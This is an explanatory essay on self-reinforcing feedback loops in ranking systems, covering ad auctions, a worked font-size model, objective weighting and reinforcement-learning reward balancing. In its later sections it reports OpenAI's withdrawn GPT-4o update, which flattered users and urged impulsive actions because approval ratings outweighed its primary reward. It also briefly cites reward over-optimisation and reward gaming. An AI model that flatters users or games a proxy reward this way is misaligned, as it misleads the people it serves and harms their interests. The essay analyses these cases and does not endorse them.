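# Self-reinforcing feedback loops in optimised systems: the case of ad ranking and font size

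## How ads are chosen by predicted clicks, and how a loop forms

A self-reinforcing feedback loop is a cycle in which a rise in some quantity causes it to rise further. Such loops can form in optimised systems, which people build or train to make a measured number as large as possible, when the system's own output changes that number. Online advertising is a well-documented case. A website predicts which items its visitors will click, gives those items a better place or larger type, and counts the clicks that follow. Some of those clicks come from the larger type. If the software treats them all as signs of appeal, it enlarges the type again. The version with news headlines and font size comes from *Machine Learning*, a 2014 Google workshop paper by Sculley, Davydov and colleagues on the long-run costs of maintaining systems that learn from data.

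### How a search engine places an ad

Advertisers write ads and name the searches beside which they want to appear. Users type queries. The publisher, here the company that runs the search engine, picks the ads for each results page and earns money when a user clicks one. Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, set out the procedure in detail, with experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. It runs afresh for every query:

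1. The engine collects the eligible ads, those whose advertisers asked to appear on such a query, together with their bids. A bid is the most an advertiser will pay for one click.
2. For each eligible ad and each position on the page, a statistical model estimates the probability that the user will click the ad there. Over many showings this probability amounts to the ad's click-through rate (CTR), the share of showings that end in a click.
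3. The engine multiplies the bid by the predicted probability. The product is the rank-score, roughly what one showing would earn if the advertiser paid its full bid.
4. The engine fills the positions with the combination of ads that has the largest total rank-score. It leaves out any ad whose score falls below a minimum, the reserve.
5. If the user clicks, the advertiser pays the smallest bid that would have kept its ad in the same place.

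In an invented example, three shops bid on the query "running shoes", and the page has room for two ads.

| Shop | Bid per click | Predicted CTR in top position | Rank-score | Place | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $2.00 | 2% | 4.0 cents | second | $1.50 |
| Birch | $1.20 | 5% | 6.0 cents | top | $0.80 |
| Cedar | $1.50 | 2% | 3.0 cents | none | none |

Birch bids the least and wins the best position. It also pays the least, 80 cents, because that bid would have matched Alder's score (80 cents × 5% = 4 cents). Alder pays $1.50, the bid at which its score would equal Cedar's. Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, likewise describes how an advertiser with a better ad can take a higher position than a rival with a higher bid, and pay less.

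Birch's place depends on its predicted click rate of 5%, which the model derives from past clicks. If the prediction fell below about 3.3%, Birch's score would drop below Alder's and the two ads would swap places.

### What the engine maximises

The objective of a system is the quantity its builders design it to maximise. In the plain auction above, this is the total rank-score, which publishers found too narrow. In *Computational Advertising & Causality*, a conference tutorial, Bottou (2013) explained why revenue per page is a poor target on its own. Publishers can raise revenue by filling the mainline, the space directly above the search results, with ads, but users soon leave. They can also raise it by increasing reserve prices, but then advertisers leave.

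Engineers therefore add further terms to the score, for instance for the relevance of an ad or the satisfaction of users. The objective becomes a weighted sum, and each term in it is a component:

objective = (weight 1 × predicted click value) + (weight 2 × relevance) + …

Suppose human judges rate Alder's ad 0.9 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, and Birch's 0.3, and the engineers decide that a full point of relevance is worth 4 cents. Alder's total is now 4.0 + 3.6 = 7.6 cents and Birch's is 6.0 + 1.2 = 7.2, so Alder takes the top position. Facebook's ad auction has used a similar formula. *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy* defines an ad's total value as the bid times the estimated rate of the desired action, plus a term for "user value" that covers factors such as ad quality and how often a person has already seen the ad.

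Engineers can also reduce the influence of the click prediction, which may be wrong, and rely more on bids. Bottou and colleagues describe raising the predicted click probability to a power below one, called a "squashing exponent", before multiplying it by the bid. With an exponent of one half, the scores in the example are 2.00 × √0.02 = 0.283 for Alder and 1.20 × √0.05 = 0.268 for Birch, so Alder wins again.

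Most components are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the publisher wants. Engineers can't measure a user's lasting satisfaction from a results page, so they use relevance ratings from human judges instead. Clicks are another proxy, but they can be misleading. Bottou and colleagues point out that a deceptive ad can attract many clicks and send every user who clicks to a spam site.

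By 2013 so many adjustments had accumulated that Bottou, who worked on the system at Microsoft, wrote of their combined effects, "I have never met anyone who could explain them to me." The list of factors is longer today, and Google names six main ones in its auction: the bid, the quality of the ad and of the page behind it, the expected effect of extra content in the ad, minimum thresholds, the context of the search, and how closely the competing ads are matched.

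### Prominence

Prominence is how noticeable a publisher makes an item through its position, font size, colour or wording, and it affects how often users click. An ad in the mainline, for example, is easier to notice than one in the sidebar, so users are more likely to click it if it is relevant and more likely to be annoyed by it if it is not.

In Google's search ads, an ad's overall score, its Ad Rank, affects more than its position. Google's *About assets* describes add-ons, such as extra links, images and call buttons, that make an ad more visible and often bring it more clicks. Google attaches them only when the ad's Ad Rank clears a minimum, and ads in higher positions get the first chance at the limited space. Ad Rank already includes the add-ons' expected effect, so the clicks an ad is predicted to gain from being more prominent help decide whether it becomes more prominent. Google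 limits this effect by not letting add-ons in a lower position raise an ad's expected CTR above what a higher position would give it.

An ad's click count thus mixes its appeal with its treatment. Researchers call the part that is due to placement position bias.

### From clicks back to predictions

Each time an ad is shown, the system records which ad appeared, where, and whether the user clicked. Engineers train the click model on these records, and later retrain it on data gathered while an earlier version was in use. *GRAB* (2026), which presents a new click-prediction model for advertising, describes a system that logs impressions and user actions, trains on the logs offline, and releases an updated model every hour.

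Those logs contain clicks only for ads that the engine showed. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) makes this point about more than 11 million records of mobile ads, which the advertising company Avazu released in 2014. The existing system chooses which ads enter such data, so the data are rarely a uniform sample of what a new system would face. According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023), a loop runs through the model exactly when the new training data depend on decisions made with the model's help. Retraining a weather model on yesterday's rainfall creates no such loop, because the forecast does not affect the rain, but an ad engine's predictions affect which ads are shown and can therefore collect clicks.

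Bottou's tutorial contains a worked example of what follows. There are two equally common queries and three ads, every bid is $1, and each page has one ad. The true click probabilities are:

| Query | Cheap jewelry | Cheap automobiles | Engagement rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cheap diamonds" | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| "google" | 2% | 2% | 2% |

At the start the engine picks ads at random, and the average CTR is 4%. Engineers then fit a crude model whose only input is whether the query and the ad share a word. "Cheap diamonds" shares a word with the ads for cheap jewelry and cheap automobiles, and these two pairs average 4.5%. The other four pairs average 3.75%. When the engine uses this model, it shows jewelry or automobiles for "cheap diamonds" and never engagement rings, the best ad on the list. The average CTR drops to 3.25%, which is worse than random selection. Selecting ads by their true click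 probabilities would give 5.5%.

After retraining, the model fits its data more closely, but the engine's choice of ads is no better. The estimate for pairs with a shared word stays at 4.5%, while the estimate for the rest falls to 2%, because the data no longer include the rings for the one query where they did well. This makes the case for the engine's choice seem stronger. No amount of further data of this kind will include the rings. Bottou calls the result a "black hole". An ad can fall into it by accident, and a new ad can start in it.

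A more realistic click model, with more than one input, would rank the rings correctly if it had the random data from the start. It could not do so with the later data, because an input that singles out rings for "cheap diamonds" would match no record, and an engineer who tested it would find no benefit.

This example is a case of lock-in, in which an early or accidental choice keeps producing the data that justify it. It is not a runaway, in which growth continues until something outside the loop stops it, because the estimated lead of the word-sharing ads widens from 0.75 to 2.5 percentage points in one round of retraining and then stays there.

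A system can escape lock-in by exploring, which means showing some items at random to learn about them. Exploration usually sacrifices clicks now for better predictions later, and the best balance is hard to calculate. Bottou and colleagues settle for using the best settings found so far while always keeping a minimum amount of exploration. Over four weeks on Bing, they randomly varied auction settings (the squashing exponent and the mainline reserves) instead of choosing individual ads at random, and collected data on 12 million results pages.

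Researchers are still working on this problem. *Guiding the Recommender* (2026) studies automatic bidding for promoted content, where a bidder can pay for an impression partly because it will help train the click model. In one experiment, the researchers train a click model on a small early slice of data, run the later data as a series of auctions, and retrain the model on the original slice plus only the impressions that the bidder won. The bidding rule therefore affects the next model as well as the immediate return.

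### Loops that reinforce and loops that correct

In a self-reinforcing loop, a change leads to further change in the same direction. For example, a microphone too close to its own loudspeaker picks up the sound the loudspeaker plays, and the loudspeaker then plays it again. A self-correcting loop counteracts the change, as when a room grows too warm and the thermostat switches off the heating until the room cools. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control engineering textbook, lists the thermostat among the early examples of feedback and notes that feedback can also make a system unstable if designers use it badly.

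Loop gain is the size of the change that returns after one trip round the loop, divided by the size of the change that started it. Suppose a singer adds ten units of sound at the microphone and five come back from the loudspeaker, so the loop gain is one half. The next trip returns 2.5 units, the one after that 1.25, and the total settles at twenty, which is louder than the singer alone. If the amplifier is turned up until twelve units come back for every ten, the gain is 1.2. Each trip then adds more than the one before, and the sound grows to a howl until it reaches the limit of the equipment. A self-reinforcing loop can therefore still settle, as long as its gain stays below one.

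An ad engine contains both reinforcing and correcting loops. Retraining the engine on clicks that an ad received partly because it was prominent can reinforce that ad's lead. Users tend to correct excesses, because people who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine. Advertisers change their bids when clicks don't lead to sales. Bottou also includes the programmers, hundreds of them at Bing, who change the engine based on the data it produces.

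These loops run at very different speeds. Bottou and colleagues estimate that the effect of ads on the satisfaction of users and advertisers takes a few weeks to become measurable, while the system in *GRAB* releases a new model every hour. The two figures come from different companies, more than a decade apart. If they are at all typical, an engine could retrain several hundred times before the correction from its users can be measured.

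Researchers disagree about what is at fault when a loop of this kind does harm. Some argue that the fault is in estimation, because the model attributes clicks to the ad itself when its placement caused them. Others point to the way systems are combined, since separate teams can build a click predictor and a layout tool that each work well alone but form a loop when connected. A third group argues that the objective is at fault, because maximising clicks favours larger type even when the system's estimates are perfect.

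## The font-size example worked through with numbers

Sculley and colleagues describe a news site where one program predicts each headline's CTR and another chooses its font size. The font-size program starts using the predicted CTR as an input, perhaps without the knowledge of the people who maintain the predictor. Because readers click large headlines more often, this creates a feedback loop between the two programs. Sculley and colleagues find it easy to imagine that such a system would "gradually and endlessly increase the size of all headlines."

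The font-size example is a thought experiment, and the 2014 paper names no site where it happened. The paper's best-known later version, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), instead illustrates feedback with a web page on which one system selects products and another selects reviews, and with a pair of stock-market models at rival investment firms.

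The ad version has the same structure as the headline version. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that shows popular ads in larger type, so that a "small transient burst of popularity" can carry an ad to "permanent dominance". The paper credits the example to Bottou and colleagues. The predicted outcome is that a few lucky ads beat the rest, whereas in the headline version everything grows. A small model shows what each outcome requires.

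### A model with two exponents

The model needs one rule for the readers and one for the module. The readers' rule gives the CTR of a headline at a given size:

CTR = q × (s / 12)^a

Here s is the font size in points and q is the headline's CTR at 12 points, which represents its own appeal. The exponent a measures how strongly readers respond to size. If a is 0.5, doubling the size multiplies the clicks by √2, or about 1.41. The module's rule turns that CTR into the next size:

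next size = 12 × (CTR / c)^b

The reference c is the CTR at which the module sets a headline in 12-point type, and b determines how much the module changes the font size when the CTR differs from c. Engineers choose b and c, whereas a and q depend on the readers.

Logarithms make the combined rule simple. Let x = ln(s / 12), which is zero at 12 points, positive for larger type and negative for smaller. Putting the first rule into the second gives:

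next x = b ln(q / c) + ab x

The first term is the constant effect of the headline's appeal. The second is the share of the current enlargement that comes back after one round, so the loop gain is a times b. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) treats the general case, in which each round of training and use changes a whole distribution of data rather than the single number used here.

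Suppose a headline's CTR at 12 points, q, is 2.2% and the reference CTR, c, is 2%, so that q/c = 1.1. The table shows the headline's font size in points for three values of b, with a = 0.5.

| Round | b = 1 (gain 0.5) | b = 2 (gain 1) | b = 3 (gain 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 17.6 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 21.3 | 46.7 |
| 4 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 122.5 |
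| Long run | 14.5 | no limit | no limit |

With b = 1, the module first measures a CTR of 2.2% and sets the headline at 12 × 1.1 = 13.2 points. The larger type raises the CTR to 2.31%, so the module increases the size to 13.8 points. Each increase is roughly half the previous one, and the size settles near 14.5 points with a CTR of 2.42%. The headline's lead over the reference has grown from 10% to 21%. Whenever the gain is below one, the size settles at 12 × (q/c)^(b/(1 − ab)).

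With b = 2, every round multiplies the size by 1.21. If the site retrains its predictor hourly, the headline reaches about 1,160 points, or 16 inches, within a day. With b = 3, the growth rate also rises, from 33% in the first round to 162% in the fourth. Growth must eventually stop because a CTR can't exceed 100%, but in the model, CTR reaches 100% only when the type is about 29 feet tall.

Amodei and colleagues point out that engineers can catch obviously broken ad loops in testing, or replace the system if it performs badly. A 122-point headline is hard to miss, but one at 14.5 points looks normal even though it gets 10% more clicks than it would at 12 points.

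The same equation shows what happens after a brief burst of popularity. Take a headline exactly at the reference, q = c, that some accident has pushed up to 13 points:

- At a gain of 0.5 it returns to 12.5, 12.2 and 12.1 points, and the accident fades.
- At a gain of 1 it stays at 13 points indefinitely, which is a case of lock-in.
- At a gain of 1.5 it grows to 13.5, 14.4, 15.7 and 18.0 points, and continues.

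The "permanent dominance" of the ad version therefore requires a gain above one. With a gain that high, a headline's starting size can matter more than its appeal. For example, with b = 3, a headline whose appeal is 10% below the reference grows from 24 points to 24.7, 25.9 and then 27.7, while one whose appeal is 10% above the reference shrinks from 6 points to 5.6 and then 5.2.

### What it would take for all headlines to grow

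A gain above one doesn't enlarge every headline. If the reference stays at 2% and b is 3, a headline with a CTR of 1.8% at 12 points shrinks to 8.7, then 5.4, then 2.7 points, while one with a CTR of 2.2% grows to 46.7.

All headlines grow from 12 points only if the reference, c, is below the appeal of the weakest one. This could happen if engineers set c at 1.5% when the site attracted fewer clicks and never updated it. With b = 2, headlines with CTRs of 1.8%, 2.0% and 2.2% would then grow by 44%, 78% and 115% in every round.

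Headlines on a news site are soon replaced, but the growth can pass from old ones to new ones through the predictor. If font size is not among its inputs, the predictor will learn from a period of large type only that headlines on this site get many clicks. It will then predict higher CTRs for new headlines, and the module will start them at larger sizes.

A module that compares headlines with the page average behaves differently. Take two headlines with CTRs of 2.2% and 1.82% at 12 points, and let the reference be the geometric mean of their current CTRs, which is the square root of the product. It starts at 2%. With b = 3 the sizes are:

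| Round | Stronger headline | Weaker headline |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 24.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 46.7 | 3.1 |

The two sizes always multiply to 144, so one headline can grow only as the other shrinks. An ordinary average constrains the sizes more tightly. At least one headline must have a CTR at or below the average, so its size can't exceed 12 points. On a page of n headlines, the winner's CTR can't be more than n times the average, so its size can't exceed 12 × n^b points. For two headlines and b = 3, that limit is 96 points.

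The outcome that Sculley and colleagues imagined thus depends on both a high gain and a fixed reference that is too low, whereas the outcome in the ad version can arise with either kind of reference.

Whether every headline grows also depends on how size attracts readers. In the model, a 24-point headline gets the same number of clicks whether its neighbours are at 12 points or 48. Peschel and Orquin (2013), in *A review of the findings and theories on surface size effects*, found three studies of how enlarging one element of a page or label affects the others. The others tended to lose attention, though not consistently. If readers responded only to a headline's size relative to its neighbours, enlarging everything would bring no extra clicks. In the example with the neglected reference, the average size would then rise to about 21 points in one round and stay there, while the individual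 headlines continued to diverge in size.

### What a size cap does

The obvious safeguard is to limit the font size. Suppose the engineers restrict type to between 9 and 36 points and leave b at 3. The headline with a CTR of 2.2% at 12 points reaches 36 points in the third round and stops growing.

A much better headline, with a CTR of 2.6% at 12 points, reaches the cap in the second round. From then on the two headlines are the same size. Their CTRs in the site's data still differ, at about 3.8% and 4.5%, but a reader who judges appeal by size can no longer tell which is better. Weak headlines likewise collect at 9 points, so the page ends up with two sizes.

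The cap stops the runaway but also makes early success hard to undo. Type at 36 points multiplies a headline's clicks by √3, or about 1.73, which helps keep it at that size. Its CTR at 12 points would have to fall below 1.67% before the module reduced its size, so a story whose appeal fades from 2.2% to 1.8% keeps the largest type on the page. A headline at the 9-point minimum needs an appeal of about 2.1% before it can grow. A headline with an appeal between 1.67% and 2.1% can therefore be locked in at either extreme, depending on its history.

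Amodei and colleagues discuss a related remedy, capping the reward that a system can collect. They think a cap may work in some cases, but that it can't prevent every way of gaming a reward and may be hard to set well. In the font model, capping the CTR that the module counts has the same effect as capping the font size. If the module counts no CTR above about 2.9%, the type stops growing at 36 points, but the headlines still end up at that size.

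Lowering the gain avoids the pile-up. With b = 1, headlines whose CTRs at 12 points are 1.8%, 2.2% and 2.6% settle at 9.7, 14.5 and 20.3 points. They remain in order of appeal, although their sizes exaggerate the differences in appeal.

Search engines have tested larger type for ads, but the reported tests used one fixed enlargement, not a sliding scale. In July 2020 Google tested a headline format with a first line around 50% larger than usual, according to 9to5Google (2020). Marvin, in *Google blows up ad headline font in new test*, captured a results page with the larger type on only the top ad, while another observer's capture showed it on all the ads above the ordinary results. In August 2025 Microsoft was testing ad titles about 5 pixels taller than those of ordinary results, according to a comparison in Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Testing Tests Larger Titles For Ads In Bing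 Search* (2025).

None of these reports describes a module that sets type size directly from CTR. But an ad's rank depends partly on its predicted CTR, so giving only the top ad larger type could still create a feedback loop. If a is 0.5, type that is 50% larger brings 22% more clicks. If the engine's predictions did not correct for type size, a rival with the same bid would need a CTR more than 22% higher at the same type size to take the top place. The advantage would not grow further, because there are only two type sizes.

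### Which values are realistic

The value of 0.5 for a is only an illustration, and research on attention is consistent with a wide range of values. Most of the 19 eye-tracking studies that Peschel and Orquin reviewed found that larger objects attract more attention, and those that bear on the shape of the effect suggest diminishing returns. In one early study, 30 people looked at half-page magazine ads for 0.74 times as long as at full-page ones, which implies an exponent of about 0.43 on area. Type grows in both height and width, so its area rises with the square of the font size, and a would be about 0.87.

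In *Attention Capture and Transfer in Advertising*, Pieters and Wedel analysed 1,363 print ads seen by more than 3,600 consumers and concluded that text captures attention in direct proportion to its surface size, which would make a equal to 2. With b = 1, the first estimate gives a gain of 0.87, so the loop settles, and the second gives a gain of 2, so it runs away. Both estimates are based on the gaze of people reading print, and a longer look doesn't necessarily lead to a click.

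Click data from ordinary web pages don't settle the matter. Chartbeat's *Data-Driven Web Design* compared homepage links on 294 publishing sites and found that larger ones generally received more clicks per visitor. It also noted that the causation could run the other way, since publishers give more space to the stories they expect people to read. The problem is serious in the font model, where size is exactly proportional to CTR once a page has settled with b = 1, whatever the value of a. A graph of clicks against size would therefore show only the module's rule, not how readers respond to size.

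Experiments avoid this difficulty because the researchers decide which items to make prominent. In *Nudges for news recommenders*, Mattis, Heitz and colleagues (2025) ran a seven-day field experiment with a news app in the United Kingdom and found that prominent positioning led people to select more of the environmental stories. The experiment varied position but not type size.

The value of b depends on who controls the page, and it seems to be small where editors do. Zamith (2016), in *On Metrics-Driven Homepages*, followed the homepages of 14 American news organisations for two months and found that an item's popularity had only limited effects on its later prominence. Zamith also summarises an earlier study of three New York sites by Lee, Lewis and Powers, which found that a rise of one place in popularity led on average to a fall of 0.15 places in prominence. That implies a slightly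 negative b, and so a self-correcting loop. One plausible reason is that editors move a story down once many readers have seen it.

An automatic module has no such habits, and its designers can make b as large as they like. The simulation study *A complex systems perspective of news recommender systems* includes a "feedback exponent" similar to b and tests whole-number values from 1 to 10. If a is 0.5, setting b to 2 or more would give the font loop a gain of at least one.

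Newspaper records offer an indirect check on the whole loop. *What is Popular Gets More Popular?* (Trilling, Dubèl and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12.1 million article views at five Dutch regional newspapers over 13 weeks. Better placement and promotion increased an article's views, but the effects were short-lived, with exceptions mostly on social media. A gain below one would produce this pattern, but the pattern is weak evidence about the gain because interest in a news story fades even when its display stays the same.

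### What the model leaves out

The model's most important simplification is that a stays constant at every size. If returns diminish, as the eye-tracking research suggests, the gain falls as the type grows, and a loop whose gain starts above one may eventually settle. We can test this by changing the readers' rule to CTR = q × (1 + 0.5 ln(s / 12)), which matches the original near 12 points but flattens afterwards. With q/c = 1.1 and b = 3, the gain starts at 1.5 and drops below one at about 33 points. The headline keeps growing past that point and settles at about 263 points, or more than three and a half inches, which is too large for any newspaper site to use.

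The model also assumes that the predictor estimates each headline's new CTR exactly after every round. A real headline shown a few hundred times might get a few extra or missing clicks by chance, and the module would change its type size in response. The resulting errors fade at a low gain, but at a high gain they become the accidental head starts described above. Finally, the model assumes that readers never tire of large type or learn to ignore it. If they did, q would fall as the type grew, creating a second, self-correcting loop that would counteract the first.

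## How one part of an objective comes to outweigh the others

The font-size module responds to a single number, the predicted click-through rate. Most ranking systems add several components together, such as predicted clicks and relevance in a search engine. One component can come to determine almost the entire ranking without anyone planning it. This can happen without a feedback loop, though a loop can make it happen much faster.

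### Written weight and effective weight

A component's written weight is the number that multiplies it in the formula, and its effective weight is its actual influence on what the system does. Suppose a search engine scores ads as 0.5 × clicks + 0.5 × relevance, with both components on a scale from 0 to 1. On one results page, the competing ads have click scores between 0.2 and 0.8 but relevance ratings between 0.80 and 0.84. Clicks can then change an ad's total by up to 0.30 and relevance by only 0.02, so clicks have fifteen times the influence on the order of the ads, despite the equal written weights. A rough measure of effective weight is therefore the written weight multiplied by the spread of the component's scores among the candidates.

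In 2023, Twitter (now X) published the weights its ranking system uses to score posts. The system predicts the probability that a user will take each of several actions on a post, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. According to Twitter's documentation, quoted on the web page *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company first chose weights that would make each component contribute "a near-equal amount to the score" on average. Rare actions therefore received large weights. In the page's example, a 20% chance of a like adds 0.10 to a post's score, while a 1% chance of a reply that the post's author then engages with adds 0.75. Equal average contributions don't guarantee equal influence on the ranking, because a component that adds the same amount to every post doesn't change their order.

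Anyone who reads only the written weights can badly misjudge how much each part of an objective matters. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of a later version of X's code, explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one viewer, not counts of past reports and likes. It corrects a popular claim that one user's report against a post cancels 468 likes, a figure obtained by dividing the size of the weight on reports, 234, by the weight on likes, 0.5. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all.

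A change in a post's score can produce a much larger or smaller change in its audience. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that the posts' reach could have risen by less than double or by more than fourfold, depending on how users and the ranking system responded to each other. A simulation in the institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* illustrates why. When users became 10% less likely to see a post in their feeds, its reach barely changed. When they became 20% less likely to see it, its reach fell tenfold, because the post no longer spread beyond the poster's immediate network.

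Developers of language models face a similar problem in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. One common method, GRPO, adds up the rewards for each response and then rescales the totals within a group of responses to the same prompt. *GDPO* (2026) points out that this order loses information. If one of two responses earns nothing and the other earns a point on each of two rewards, the better response receives a training signal of 0.71 after rescaling, the same as if it had earned only one point. The GDPO method rescales each reward before adding them, so the better response receives 1.41.

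*MO-GRPO* (2025) also normalises each reward separately, to prevent an imbalance of scale. This brings the effective weights closer to the written ones, but if the responses hardly differ on some reward, dividing by that small spread magnifies differences that may be noise.

### Why the easiest component moves most

A component's influence also depends on how easily the system can raise that component's score. Suppose a news feed's objective gives equal weight to a click score and a relevance score, and the feed has two independent settings. One unit of the first setting raises the click score by 3 points, and one unit of the second raises the relevance score by 1 point.

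Many optimisers work by gradient ascent: at each step they change every setting in proportion to how much that setting would improve the objective. The click setting therefore moves three times as far as the relevance setting. Each unit of that movement is also worth three times as many points, so the click score rises nine times as much. In general:

rise in a component ∝ written weight × (points gained per unit of change)²

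To make the two scores rise equally, the engineers would have to give relevance nine times the weight of clicks.

A change often raises one component of the objective and lowers another. A more sensational headline might add 3 points to the click score and take 1 point from relevance. With equal weights, the optimiser makes such changes, and it continues to do so unless relevance has more than three times the weight of clicks.

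In *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a lecture on training language models from human feedback, Lambert gives the intuition that reinforcement learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move". "Always" is too strong for the simple case above, because a large enough weight on relevance would reverse the result, and an easy component may eventually have little room left to rise. But to choose that weight in advance, the engineers would need to know how easily each component moves, which can change during training.

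### A model in which weight attracts more weight

The written weights in these examples stay fixed, but in practice companies revise theirs. According to the Twitter documentation quoted in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the company "periodically adjusted the weights to optimize for platform metrics." A small invented model shows what such adjustments can do.

An objective has two components, engagement and quality, with weights p and 1 − p. In each round, a team or an automatic tuning program checks which component has shown the larger measured gain and moves weight towards it:

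next log-odds of p = log-odds of p + 0.05 + k(2p − 1)

The log-odds of p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when the weights are equal and rises as engagement takes a larger share. The constant 0.05 is the advantage engagement has from being easier to move. The last term represents the feedback loop, where 2p − 1 is engagement's lead in weight, p − (1 − p), and k measures how far a component's weight raises its own measured score. The measured gains don't depend on the weights when k is zero. If k is positive, more weight on engagement makes the system produce more engagement, which the team then takes as a reason to add weight.

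The table shows engagement's weight, starting from an even split.

| Round | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Engagement's weight grows even without the loop (k = 0), because engagement is easier to move. The weight would take 44 rounds to reach 0.90 at k = 0, but the loop shortens this to eight at k = 1. For the first few rounds, growth with the loop is hard to tell from growth without it, so a team that saw the weight go from 0.50 to 0.53 would have little reason to suspect a loop.

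The font module calculated each size from scratch, so the size could settle if the loop gain was below one. In this model, each round adds to the existing weight. Starting from an even split, any positive k makes each step in the log-odds larger than the last, and the weight levels off only because a share can't exceed one.

The outcome also depends on the starting weights. At k = 1, if engagement starts with a weight below 0.475, quality's lead outweighs engagement's 0.05 advantage, and weight moves towards quality instead. At 0.45, for instance, the log-odds fall by 0.05 in the first round. A strong loop can therefore entrench whichever component the designers initially favoured, even if it is the harder one to move.

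Replies on X may be a real case of a component that raises its own score. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but seemed to have an outsized effect on what X showed. Users often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and X then showed them more posts of that kind, which gave them more to reply to. This can happen even if the weight assigned to replies stays the same. The researchers describe the result as "runaway feedback loops", but their study was observational and covered two months, so it doesn't establish how much of each change carried over into the next round.

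Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a similar explanation. Bier said the reply predictor had contributed more than anything else to users seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that the company cut ragebait by an order of magnitude by giving predicted replies to friends' posts a "15x boost". The code described in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* seems to contain the same change, but it adds a bonus of 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

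### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

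OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. This update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's responses. It also changed the model's memory of users and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

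The primary signal lost effective weight, which could have happened without anyone lowering its written weight. Suppose a primary reward has a weight of 1 and its scores have a spread of 1 across the model's responses. Engineers then add a user rating with a weight of 0.5 and a spread of 2. Each signal now has half of the influence, although the primary reward's written weight is still 1. OpenAI gives no figures for its own weights, but it notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

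Lambert says the thumbs signal "overpowered the primary rewards." OpenAI is more cautious, calling its assessment early and attributing the shift toward sycophancy to a combination of changes, which these user ratings probably amplified. It also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Before the release, the model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of tasks such as mathematics, coding and chat. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers'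 unease, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call."

The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. The measures OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on them whether it helps people or flatters them.

OpenAI's account supports the explanation that one component was too strong, or the primary one too weak, but offers little support for the idea that a component strengthened itself. In that case, OpenAI would have responded to the higher ratings by giving them more weight, or retrained the model on ratings of its own flattering answers, and the flattery would have increased again. The company describes a single update with a newly added reward, and it began the full rollback three days after the release was complete. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,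 attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback" and mentions thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, so earlier versions may have relied on them in some form. OpenAI does not report in either statement that the weight of these ratings grew from one version to the next.

The decision to release resembles one round of the two-component model, since a measured gain in approval led to the use of a version that put more emphasis on approval. Experiments on models trained on user feedback could test whether further rounds would have made the flattery worse.

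A fixed reward can do this kind of damage without any loop. Lambert's lecture describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then trained a language model to maximise only the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept climbing, while the large model's score peaked and then fell. The language model had become better at earning a reward that was an imperfect proxy, though nobody had reweighted the objective between rounds.

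### Facebook's points for reactions and comments

Facebook's case is older and ran for years instead of days. Drawing on internal documents, Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before in late 2017, and that in December the company planned a new measure for ranking posts. Facebook called the measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the change of direction in January 2018.

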